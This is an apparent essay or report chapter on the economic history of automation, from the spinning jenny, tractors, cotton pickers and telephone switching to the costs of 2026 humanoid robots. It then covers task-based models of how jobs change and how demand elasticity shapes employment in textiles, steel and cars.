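Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, criticised Allen's calculation because it assumes that a spinner buys an expensive machine and then leaves it idle for two-thirds of the time she used to spend spinning, although Allen himself had written that women bought jennies to earn more. Their own calculation keeps his prices and wages but assumes that the spinner still works 100 days and sells three times as much yarn.

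| Yearly return on a jenny | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Allen: same yarn, fewer days | 38% | 2.5% |
| Critics: same days, more yarn | 138.8% | 53.5% |

According to the second row, the French should have bought jennies too. Allen (2011) replied in *The Spinning Jenny* by restating his comparison, in which spinning 100 pounds of cotton a year was cheaper with a jenny in England and with a wheel in France.

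That is true, but it does not answer the point about the idle machine. A different weakness is that the critics assume the spinner can sell three times as much yarn at the old price. One woman in a village might do that, but a whole country of spinners would need many new customers. On the critics' inputs, a French spinner would still have earned 15% if the price of spinning had fallen by a little over a third, and an English one if it had fallen by about half. On either method, low wages made the jenny a weaker purchase in France, but they probably aren't the only reason the French bought so few. The critics concluded that the question was open.

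### Tractors

Tractors spread slowly through American farming between 1910 and 1960. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) reproduces this slow spread in a model of the farm economy without the obstacles often used to explain such delays, such as farmers not having heard of the machine or being unable to borrow to buy it. Adoption was slow partly because tractors were still improving, but mostly because wages were low at first, which made it cheap to keep using horses even though they needed a lot of labour.

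When both methods need a driver, the choice between them can depend on the wage. Suppose ploughing an acre takes four hours of labour and $1 of feed and upkeep with horses, or one hour and $2 of running costs with a tractor. The tractor saves three hours for an extra dollar. If farmhands earn 20 cents an hour, those three hours are worth 60 cents and the farmer keeps his horses. At 40 cents an hour, they are worth $1.20 and he buys the tractor.

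The model shows that a delay this long could have happened without frictions, but it can't rule them out. A farmer who could not get a loan would look the same in the sales figures as one for whom a tractor did not pay.

### The cotton picker

Picking cotton was harder to mechanise than ploughing, because the bolls ripen at different times and a machine tends to gather leaves along with them. In 1924 the farm-machinery maker International Harvester raced a mule-drawn picker that sucked up cotton through hoses against an experienced field hand near Dallas. After an hour the man was more than 50 yards ahead and his cotton was cleaner, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*. The machine also needed four men, one for each hose.

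Twenty years later the company had a much better machine, which pulled the cotton off with rotating spindles. On 2 October 1944 several hundred people came to the Hopson plantation near Clarksdale, Mississippi, to watch eight of them pick 62 bales in a day. A skilled worker picked 20 pounds an hour and a machine up to 1,000, according to the Memphis radio station WKNO (2014). The local-history guide Clio's *Hopson Plantation and The Shack Up Inn* gives the cost of harvesting a bale as $39.41 by hand and $5.26 by machine. If both pairs of figures are right, the machine cost nearly seven times as much per hour as a picker but worked 50 times as fast, so it was much the cheaper choice by the cost rule.

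But Hopson was an exceptionally good place to demonstrate the machine. Time reported that the crop came from a 28-acre field. If all 62 bales grew there, the yield was about 2.2 bales an acre, roughly four times the American average of the late 1940s. A picking machine has to drive down every row however little cotton is on it, so on an average field it would have cost closer to $21 a bale, still cheaper than hand picking but by much less. The machine-picked cotton was also of a poorer grade, though Time cited a *Business Week* report that the saving in labour more than made up for this.

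Farmers could not have bought many of the machines that year. International Harvester had announced in 1942 that its cotton picker was ready, but its Memphis factory opened only in April 1948. *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* (Heinicke and Grove, 2008) uses state records to show that the machine spread from west to east from then on.

| Region | Machines pick 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% |
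|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 |
| Mississippi Delta states | 1953 | 14 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 |
| United States | 1951 | 16 |

The West had the best yields, and its dry harvest season let a mechanical picker work four times as many hours a year as in the South. Both advantages spread the price of the machine over more cotton. The Southeast had the poorest yields and some steep, narrow fields. Its growers began using the machines only when better seed, more fertiliser and the abandonment of poorer land had raised the crop per acre. Average national yields rose from 273 pounds of cotton an acre in the late 1940s to 475 in the early 1960s.

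Some historians blame the delay on southern customs, such as planters who felt obliged to keep their workers on. Heinicke and Grove doubt this, because the Delta and the Southeast shared those customs but the Delta mechanised seven years earlier. Better schooling may have helped the West to start first, but Heinicke and Grove's estimates of that effect vary too much to be conclusive.

Weeding also slowed the switch to mechanical cotton pickers. Growers needed workers to weed the young cotton until effective herbicides arrived in the mid-1950s, so many growers already had people available to pick it. Hand-picked cotton also sold for more, and some growers used people early in the season, when prices were high, and machines later.

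Economists disagree about whether higher wages or cheaper machines did more to replace hand picking of cotton. Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79% of the fall in hand picking to better wages outside farming, which drew pickers away, and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Heinicke and Grove found that adoption followed the falling cost of the machine, while pickers' wages in most states fell gradually as the machines arrived. Their figures for hand labour are probably the better guide to the costs growers were comparing, because they include recruiting, transporting and housing pickers, which the usual wage series leave out. A wage rise did end most of what little hand picking remained, after Congress extended the minimum wage to farm workers in February 1967 and pickers' pay more than doubled to $1 an hour.

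### Ninety years to replace a switchboard

Early telephone callers asked an operator to connect them, and she plugged their line into the right socket. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. According to the Richmond Fed, he offered it to the Bell System, AT&T's network, which turned it down. Other companies used it. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and by 1940 about 60% of its exchanges were dial, according to *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. The last operators to connect local calls by hand worked on Santa Catalina Island in California until 4 June 1978.

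AT&T is a useful case because the common explanations for delaying automation don't apply. It was the largest firm in the country, had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was testing automatic switches in the 1900s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) went through its records for *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* and found two main reasons for the delay.

One was that, although connecting a call is a narrow task, many other tasks depended on the operators who did it. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, billing, accounting and dealings with customers around a person who handled each call. It had to change all of these, and adapt the switch to fit them, before the machine was useful. The cost of those changes was part of the cost of the switch.

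The other reason was the size of the network. A network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about five billion for 100,000. Manual switching therefore became slower and more expensive per call as a city grew, and by the 1920s operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. An automatic switch limited this increase in cost. Small towns had little of the increase to avoid, so the switch was not worth buying there until it became cheaper or the town grew.

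AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, and it may have been slow to adopt new equipment because it had no rivals. Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation instead encouraged adoption, since AT&T could use new equipment to justify higher charges. Their argument is reasonable, but one company's history cannot show how a firm with rivals would have behaved.

### Delay and refusal

In each of these cases the old method lasted because it was still cheaper for somebody, or because switching meant changing too much else at once. The delay reflects costs at the time and is little evidence that the work is safe from machines, because costs can change quickly. The Southeast was the last cotton region to start using mechanical pickers and the fastest to finish switching, since by then the machines were proven and the gins could handle machine-picked cotton. International Harvester, which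 made the pickers, estimated in 1947 that it could sell 7,113 in total, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000.

Some machines fail for good, or at least for centuries. Allen mentions a Chinese machine for spinning hemp, invented in the thirteenth century, that fell out of use, and a steam tractor that the French government paid Cugnot to build in the eighteenth century, which nobody used commercially. Cases like these are easy to overlook because histories of technology are mostly about machines that succeeded. A long delay doesn't show whether a machine will eventually be adopted. A better clue is whether its cost per unit is falling towards the cost of doing the work by hand.

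### What a humanoid robot costs in 2026

The best public figures on humanoid robots come from Agility Robotics, which makes the warehouse robot Digit. The company filed them with securities regulators in September 2026 as it prepared to list its shares. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) reports that a Digit costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 to install and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Over five years that comes to $400,000.

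Agility told investors that a customer would recover the initial outlay in 1.1 years, assuming the robot works about 120 hours a week for five years and replaces labour that costs $30.50 an hour. That figure counts only the price of the robot. Adding installation and the yearly fee makes it about 1.4 years, which would still be an excellent investment.

The result depends almost entirely on the 120-hour week. The table spreads the $400,000 over different working weeks, ignoring interest. The last column assumes that the robot takes two hours to do one hour of human work.

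| Hours a week | Cost per robot hour | Cost per hour of human work, at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $38 | $77 |
| 80 | $19 | $38 |
| 120 | $13 | $26 |

A $400,000 robot that works at a person's speed costs less than a worker at $30.50 an hour once it runs about 50 hours a week, which takes more than one shift. At half that speed, it has to run about 100 hours a week. Many firms do not operate that long. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, put the real cost on a single shift near $51 an hour, against an industry projection of $2. The robot above costs $51 an hour if it runs about 30 hours a week.

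The table leaves out the cost of supervision. Suppose one worker at $30.50 an hour looks after five robots, clearing jams and handling dropped items. That adds about $6 to each robot hour. For robots working at half a person's speed for 120 hours a week, doing what a person does in an hour then costs $38 instead of $26, and the warehouse should keep its people. Agility's payback figure would be wrong for that customer even if the robot never broke down.

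The robots' actual working records are still short. By June 2026, Digit robots had worked a combined total of more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites. Agility's model expects two robots to work about that much over their whole lives, so nobody yet knows whether one can last the 31,000 hours it assumes. Figure's robots worked more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, about 72 an hour. Huxiu points out that no customer has published the price, working hours, human interventions and savings all for the same project.

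Robots are getting faster, but their list price leaves out the engineers' time this takes. The Chinese company Robotera spent half a year adjusting its robots at a real logistics centre to raise their speed from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, roughly a skilled worker's pace. In car factories, people were still faster in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). Unfamiliar places are harder still for robots. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that in Figure's own tests in 30 unfamiliar homes, its robots finished 56% of household tasks such as folding towels and making beds, so a cleaning firm would have to send someone along to do the rest.

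Makers shipped about four times as many humanoid robots in 2026 as in 2025, but most are in laboratories and showrooms, according to industry data in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026). Agility reports more than $300 million in orders over several years for the newest version of its Digit robot. At the full five-year cost per robot, that would pay for about 750, a tiny number compared with the robots of other kinds that Amazon already has.

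A fairly ordinary fall in price could make the robot cheaper than a worker. If a Digit cost $100,000 instead of $200,000 and the other charges stayed the same, it would cost about $29 an hour on a single shift of 40 hours a week. A warehouse paying $30.50 an hour for labour would then save about $1.50 an hour, provided the robot kept up with a person and needed nobody to watch it.

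## What happens to a job when a machine takes over one of its tasks

A robot that costs less per hour than a warehouse worker will probably still do only part of the worker's job. Suppose the worker spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week putting parcels on a belt, and a machine does that task ten times as fast. The task now takes 1.2 hours, but the other 28 hours of work remain. The total falls from 40 hours to 29.2, a drop of only 27%.

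If a task takes up a share *s* of the hours and the machine does it *k* times as fast, then:

new hours ÷ old hours = (1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*

With *s* at 30%, even an infinitely fast machine would save only 30% of the hours. How the employer can use the saving depends partly on how many people do the job. A warehouse with ten such workers needs 292 hours a week instead of 400, so it could manage with seven of them and a part-timer, while a shop with only one such worker still needs someone there.

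In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that if machines do 90% of a job, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". A worker who hands 90% of the hours to a machine that needs no attention can produce ten times as much. Everyone stays employed only if customers want ten times as much, or if the remaining tenth of the job grows.

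The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same. The most detailed evidence on this comes from a US government study of the 1890s.

### Shoes in 72 tasks and in 173

In 1894 Congress told the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected labour and the cost of production. His staff published the results in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. They chose specific products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced calf shoes, and for each one found a producer using old hand methods and a factory using modern machines. They then listed every task in order, with the workers, tools and time it took. The study made 672 of these comparisons, 626 of them in manufacturing.

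Wright thought nobody could add up all the data in the tables, and economists hardly used them for a century. In *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (2019), the economic historians Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised the tables and traced what became of each task.

The hand shoemaker did 72 tasks. He traced each customer's feet and carved a pair of lasts, the wooden forms around which he built the shoes, which took him 54 minutes a pair. The factory bought standard lasts, used them for thousands of pairs, and divided the rest of the work into 173 tasks. The shoemaker selected all his leather at once, probably from a single hide, while factory workers sorted the pieces for uppers, soles and heels separately and then matched them by eye. The machines merged a few tasks. A heavy sewing machine, for example, attached the sole and fixed the shank in one pass, which had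 taken the shoemaker two operations with two awls. Only 80 of the 173 tasks used steam power.

The table gives the averages for the 610 products that Atack and colleagues could use.

| What became of the task | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Much the same, often with power added | 67% | 46% |
| Split into several tasks | 13% | 15% |
| Merged with other tasks | 11% | 4% |
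| Both split and merged | 4% | 2% |
| Dropped | 4% | none |
| New | none | 33% |

On average, the factory needed about a seventh of the hand workers' labour time to make the same quantity. Its workers still did nearly everything the hand workers had done, in some form. A third of the factory's tasks were new, but many were short, and the new tasks together took up only 16% of the time. Engineers and firemen, who ran the steam engines, accounted for about 15% of the new tasks. Supervising, inspecting and packing made up another 20%, since no single worker was responsible for the finished product any more.

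New tasks added slightly less work per pair of shoes than the dropped tasks had taken. Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks probably raised the demand for labour. They point out that new tasks took a share of factory time five times as large as the share of hand time that dropped tasks had taken, but the two shares are of very different totals. If a batch of shoes needed 100 hours of work by hand and 14 in the factory, the dropped tasks had taken about 3 of the 100 hours, and the new ones took 16% of the 14, or a little over 2. The surviving tasks lost about 85 hours as well. A shoe industry that switched completely from hand to machine production would have had to sell seven times as many shoes to keep its workers' hours the same.

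American manufacturing and its workforce both grew enormously over the century. Atack and colleagues attribute this growth to rising productivity, and they are probably right for manufacturing as a whole. But Wright's agents collected no data on prices, sales or the number of people each trade employed, so their study cannot show that productivity was the cause.

The study has other weaknesses. Wright's staff did not choose the products or firms at random, and they looked for the most advanced factories, so the sevenfold saving is probably above the average for the time. For about three-quarters of the products, they could not find a nearby workshop still using hand methods, so they relied on old records or people who had once done the work. In one case the figures went back to 1813. They also left out goods that nobody had made by hand, such as bicycles, and so missed the jobs in making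 them.

### What saved the time, and what replaced the skill

Factories saved much of the time that work took by hand, even in operations that did not use steam or water power. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) compares 4,405 operations done by hand with their factory versions, 55% of which used steam or water power. It estimates that an unpowered operation in a factory took roughly 30% of the time it had taken by hand, and a powered one roughly 11%.

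On this comparison, power explains about a third of the time saved. That is probably too high, because owners would have put machines where they expected the largest savings. To correct for this, the historians gave an expert in the history of technology only the verbs that Wright's staff had used for the hand tasks, such as cutting, sewing and overseeing. The expert marked the ones that a machine somewhere could have done by 1900. Owners had no influence on what was technically possible, so the historians used the marks to predict which operations would get power and compared those with the rest. This lowered the share to about a quarter.

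The division of labour was associated with another 16% of the saving, though the historians don't claim this figure shows cause and effect. The average worker did nearly half of the operations on a product in the hand workshops, but only 9% in the factories. Someone who trims leather all day wastes no time changing tools and gets very quick at trimming.

In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode sorted 1,703 job titles into white-collar workers, skilled craftsmen, semi-skilled operatives and labourers. In the average operation, skilled craftsmen did 43% of the work under hand methods and 12% in the factories, while the operatives' share rose from about 50% to 83%. Powered machinery accounts for only 7% of this loss of skill in a simple comparison, or 16% when the historians use the list of verbs. The division of labour accounts for about 45%. Craftsmen lost most of their share even in the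 operations that used no power.

Job titles are a rough measure of skill, and some of the operatives were very skilled. A writer in 1912 described a man trimming shoes on a machine that cut away surplus leather with a fast-moving blade. He held the unfinished shoe upside down and turned it against the blade, and one careless movement could ruin the upper. He was an expert at this one operation, but he could not have made a whole shoe, and a new man could learn his job much faster than a boy could learn shoemaking.

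So the craftsman's job often disappeared even though most of its tasks survived. Judging by how many of his 72 tasks a machine could do, he would have seemed fairly safe. Factory workers replaced him, each doing one of his tasks, and about half of them had machines to help. Blacksmiths faced the same competition from specialised makers of ploughs and tools. Some turned to repairs and others closed, and by the end of the century census takers no longer counted blacksmithing as a manufacturing industry.

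### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Pay also depends on skill, so it matters which tasks the machine takes. In their 2025 paper *Expertise*, the MIT economist David Autor and his colleague Neil Thompson argue that if machines take the easy parts of a job, the rest demands more skill. Fewer people can do it, so those who can are better paid, but the occupation shrinks. If machines take the hard parts, many more people can do what is left, so pay falls and the occupation may grow. They found these changes in both pay and employment in four decades of American data.

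A mason who gets a powered crane no longer has to lift the stone but still cuts and sets it, so his pay should hold up. Machines in shoe factories took over the expert part of shoemaking, which opened the trade to people who had never served an apprenticeship. A farm boy looking for work would probably have welcomed that change, while an experienced shoemaker would probably have resented it.

For this reason, the number of a job's tasks that a machine could do, which economists call *exposure*, is not very informative. Autor objects that exposure alone misses the difference between experts and novices, as reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025). Autor and Thompson apply their framework to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026). They cover futures that range from gradual automation to one in which human labour is obsolete, and say it is very hard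 to know which occupations will do well.

### Why the remaining tasks can become more valuable

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor argued that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Two inputs are *complements* when more or better of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a faster crane makes masons' work more valuable if they had been waiting for stones.

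The economist Michael Kremer gave a stronger version of this idea in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In Kremer's theory, the quality of a product depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. If a product needs ten steps and workers get each one right 99% of the time, about 90% of the products come out sound. At 95% a step, only about 60% do. One bad step can waste the work done in the other nine, and improving any step is worth more when the others are already good.

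Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, use Kremer's idea to work out what happens when a machine takes some of the steps. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through their model. A job has *n* tasks, a worker divides *h* hours among them, and the quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity, *a*. The job's output is all the qualities multiplied together. If machines take over *k* of the tasks and do them at quality *θ*, the worker has more time for each of the others, and output becomes:

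output = *θ*^*k* × (*a* × *h* ÷ (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

Suppose a worker splits a ten-hour day equally among five tasks, each done at a quality of 1, and output is the five qualities multiplied together, which is also 1. A machine then takes over one task and does it exactly as well. The worker now has two and a half hours for each of the other four tasks instead of two, so their quality rises to 1.25 and output rises to 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or 2.44. Even a machine that did its task only half as well would raise output by 22%, because the worker would do the other four tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it can raise workers' pay.

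The result depends heavily on the assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality. If machines took four of the five tasks, the worker would spend all ten hours on the last one and do it five times as well as before. Giving that task to a machine four times as good as the worker originally was would then lower output. Perhaps surgeons and cabinetmakers work a little like this. But someone who puts parcels on a belt with the label facing down needs only a second or two to see the label, and more time doesn't improve the work. The freed time has value only if there are more parcels to handle. If there are, a worker who loses one of five equal tasks can handle 25% more, which is what the formula at the start of this section gives for a very fast machine, and far less than 144%.

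Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a more moderate assumption for whole industries. They treat tasks as *weak links*, meaning that output can never get far ahead of the scarcest task, however much there is of the others. With two tasks that have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a simple case of their formula is:

output = 1 ÷ (0.3 ÷ first task + 0.7 ÷ second task)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. Raising the first task tenfold increases output by 37%, and raising it to infinity increases output by 43%. The warehouse example matches the tenfold case, since work that takes 27% fewer hours gives 37% more output per hour. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert.

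If this is right, making a machine better at a task it already does soon stops helping much. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their machines had kept improving, 87% of productivity growth (growth that extra workers and equipment can't explain) through 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure is shaky, because they had ChatGPT's research tool work out which tasks industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". The general point seems sound, and it fits the experience of the Hoosac tunnellers, who needed someone to clear the rock however fast they drilled it.

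Economists who expect AI to speed up growth only slowly also assume weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this assumption explains most of their disagreement with AI researchers, who expect much larger effects. The two groups can agree about how good machines are at any one task and still disagree about whether machines will remain unable to do some necessary tasks, and for how long.

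A machine can also take over a weak link because of where that step falls in the work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps, some of which a firm can hand to AI in an unbroken chain. In their model, a firm can benefit from giving the machine a step that people do better if the machine also does the steps on either side. A sorting robot, for example, has to pick up a parcel, find the barcode and put the parcel down. Even if a person were better at finding barcodes, no warehouse would have the robot pass each parcel to someone and then take it back. Demirer and colleagues find that workers are more likely to leave a step to AI when AI already does the neighbouring steps. Their evidence is about AI, but the logic applies at least as well to physical work, because handing over a heavy object takes longer than handing over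 a file.

### Which tasks were supposed to be safe

All these arguments depend on some tasks remaining for people. For about ten years, most economists who studied automation used a rule from a 2003 paper by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane to predict which tasks those would be. The paper divided work into *routine* tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, and *non-routine* tasks, which people do without being able to explain how. Its rule was that computers would replace people at routine tasks and complement them at the rest.

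Autor, Levy and Murnane borrowed the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi's example was driving, which nobody learns from a book about cars. Their own examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. The distinction was encouraging for many manual workers. Welding the same joint on an assembly line all day is routine, and robots took over much of the spot-welding in car plants. Carrying plates through a crowded restaurant is not routine, though it needs less training than welding.

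*Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) collected predictions that had gone wrong. A type of driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. In 2013 Autor and a co-author listed taking orders and waiting at tables among tasks computers could not readily do, and later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor gave another example, recognising a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app for it came out the same year.

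Autor argued that machines had begun to learn from examples the rules that people follow without knowing it, so these tasks were more routine than they had seemed. Susskind thinks this is only part of the explanation, because a machine need not follow human rules. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining 200 million moves a second, which no person does. A system that identified skin cancer as accurately as 21 dermatologists derived its own rules from 129,450 cases. Whether people can explain how they do a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

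He is right about this, and events since 2017 have supported him, but some of his examples are weak. Restaurant tablets leave customers to enter their own orders, and somebody still has to bring the food. He cited a robotic toy seal that comforts patients as evidence that machines were taking on personal care, but comforting someone is very different from helping them out of bed. Autor, Levy and Murnane had also written that the limits they described held "at present".

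Susskind proposed replacing the category of routine tasks with *routinisable* ones, for which someone can devise a routine that a machine can follow, whether or not people work that way. This is more accurate but much less useful, because it is hard to know whether a task is routinisable until someone has built the machine. The older rule made testable predictions, and its failure is a good reason to be careful with any list of tasks that only people can do, including physical ones. In 2026 robots had difficulty folding towels in an unfamiliar home, but that may change soon.

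### When the whole job goes

Automation leaves some jobs with no tasks that could become more valuable. The economist James Bessen traced the occupations in the 1950 American census to 2010 and found that elevator operator was the only one whose disappearance he could attribute mainly to automation. Jones and Tonetti also list it among jobs that were once widespread. The operator drove the car, lined it up with the floor and opened the doors. Once machinery could do all of that, only choosing a floor remained, and passengers could do that themselves by pressing a button.

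Imas thinks the number of tasks in a job is an underrated guide to its future. If a machine takes over one task in a job of 20, the firm still needs a person for the other 19, but if the job has only one task, the firm no longer needs anyone to do it. The number of tasks also affects what firms try to automate. In Imas's example, automating a task costs $10 million. A firm has much more reason to spend the money if this is the last task that needs a person, because it then saves the whole wage.

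Imas's argument is too simple for a large employer. A firm with 400 workers who each spend a twentieth of their time on a task could automate it and manage with 380, if it could share out the remaining work. The argument is much stronger where each machine needs its own attendant. A building with four elevators needed four operators on duty however easy the controls became. Automatic levelling made their work lighter but saved no wages, and then the last improvement saved all of them at once. Similarly, in Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may adopt automation in sudden jumps even when the machines improve gradually.

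Long-haul trucking looks much the same. About three million Americans drive trucks, and according to Imas other people often do the loading and logistics, so the driver's job is mostly to drive the truck safely from one place to another. Cruise control and automatic braking have not replaced drivers, but self-driving trucks do, and companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run some commercially on limited routes. Someone will still have to refuel these trucks, check their loads and deal with breakdowns, but probably at a depot where one person can look after many trucks, so many of the driver's tasks would outlast the job, as the hand shoemaker's did.

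Imas worries about warehouses for the same reason, since many jobs there involve little besides picking, packing or moving pallets. Some firms outside the United States already run "dark warehouses", which they designed for machines from the start. These operate around the clock with very few people. A company that builds one doesn't need a robot that can handle every odd parcel in an existing warehouse, because it can also change the building, shelves and packaging to suit the robots.

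Bessen found only one occupation that automation had eliminated, but he was counting occupations, not the people in them. An occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers stays on the list as long as census takers still find a few. The count also depends on how the census groups jobs. It classed people who picked cotton for wages as farm labourers, an occupation that still exists, so the end of hand picking did not remove any occupation from the list.

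## How cheaper production can raise or cut employment in a trade

Whether a trade such as shoemaking can sell enough extra goods to keep its workers busy depends on how far the price falls and how strongly customers respond. The starting point is simple arithmetic:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

Economists measure the response by the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose a machine doubles output per worker and the price halves. If the elasticity is ε, sales grow by a factor of 2^ε. Each worker now makes twice as much, so:

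new employment ÷ old employment = 2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow to 2.83 times their original level and employment rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow to 1.41 times their original level and employment falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1, sales double and employment stays the same.

This assumes that firms pass the whole saving on to customers. A firm without rivals could keep its old price, sell the same amount and halve its workforce. It also assumes that labour is the only cost. If materials make up half the cost and don't get cheaper, doubling output per worker cuts the price by only a quarter. An elasticity of 1.5 then raises sales by 54%, and employment falls by 23%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep employment from falling.

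In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2017) checked whether savings from cheaper production reached customers in American cotton and steel. If they did, output per worker should have risen in step with wages divided by the price of the product. The correlation was 0.98 for cotton, and also 0.98 for steel until 1974, after which energy and materials became much more expensive. Two series that both rise for a century will usually correlate strongly, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. But cotton cloth became roughly a thousand times cheaper after inflation between 1810 and 2011, so mill owners didn't keep most of the savings.

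### The power loom

A hand-loom weaver raised alternate lengthwise threads, threw a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread through the gap, beat the new thread against the finished cloth and wound the cloth on. The first power looms did all of this, but a weaver still had to replace empty bobbins, mend broken threads, free jammed shuttles and retrieve any that had flown out.

Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, reports that an American weaver in 1902 minded seven or eight looms and made over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver with one hand loom in 1802. New weavers might keep a power loom running only 20% of the time because they were slow to notice and fix faults. Bessen concludes that much of the labour saving came from what weavers learned on the job.

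Despite this, factory weaving jobs grew. Bessen (2015) estimates that power looms removed 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century. (His earlier figure of 25 times the output implies a 96% reduction.) He wrote in Slate, as quoted in Techdirt's *Luddites Are Almost Always Wrong*, that the number of textile jobs quadrupled.

In the American cotton industry, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Dividing the growth in consumption by the growth in output per worker gives a little over three times as many workers, close to the fourfold increase Bessen reports.

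Cheaper cloth was only one cause of the hundredfold rise. Factories also took over weaving that families had done at home, and the American population grew about fourteenfold, from about 5 million to 76 million. If the hundredfold figure is a national total, as it seems to be, the average American was using about seven times as much cotton cloth. Without population growth, a sevenfold rise in sales and a thirtyfold rise in output per worker would have cut employment by about three-quarters. Bessen is right that growing demand kept the trade growing, but over the whole century more of that demand came from additional customers than from each customer buying more.

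The new factory jobs were also little help to Britain's hand-loom weavers, whose "golden age" gave way to poverty and unemployment, according to Allen's *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017).

The growth did not last. American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth employed 350,000 production workers in 1950, 120,000 in 1995 and 16,000 in 2011.

### Full wardrobes

Cotton jobs multiplied in the nineteenth century but not in the twentieth, although productivity growth did not speed up. Output per worker grew by 3% a year from 1820 to 1900 and by 2.9% a year over the whole period from 1820 to 1995. Bessen, in *Automation and jobs*, attributes the change in employment to demand. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothes and bought more when cloth became cheaper. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full wardrobes and were using cloth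 for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts increased sales only slightly.

The same kind of progress can first create jobs and then destroy them. Suppose a village has 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth. The most valuable, such as a first shirt, is worth $10 to somebody, the least valuable is worth almost nothing, and the rest are evenly spaced in between. People buy a yard for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $20 a day, and the price of cloth just covers their pay.

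| Yards a weaver makes in a day | Price of a yard | Yards sold | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | $8 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | $5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 10 | $2 | 80 | 8 |
| 20 | $1 | 90 | 4.5 |

In this village all the money spent on cloth goes to weavers, so their work grows only while cheaper cloth leads people to spend more on cloth in total. Total spending rises until the price falls to $5. Below $5, people already have cloth for most of its valuable uses, and each improvement in the loom cuts the weavers' work.

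Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, fitted a curve based on the same idea to two centuries of American data and estimated the elasticity for three industries at the start and end of his series.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars and trucks | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

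At the 1910 figure, a 1% price cut would have raised motor vehicle sales by nearly 7%. Henry Ford introduced his assembly line three years later, when most Americans still could not afford a car. In all three industries, employment rose for decades while output per worker grew quickly, and then employment fell.

The curve matches consumption per person very closely, and the employment figures Bessen derives from it follow the actual rise and fall. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many smooth curves would fit series that mostly move in one direction, and he chose three industries where employment was already known to have risen and then fallen. He calls the elasticities "very rough", and they come from the two ends of each curve, where estimates are least reliable. The general pattern is much more believable than the exact numbers, since it would be strange if people never had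 enough cloth.

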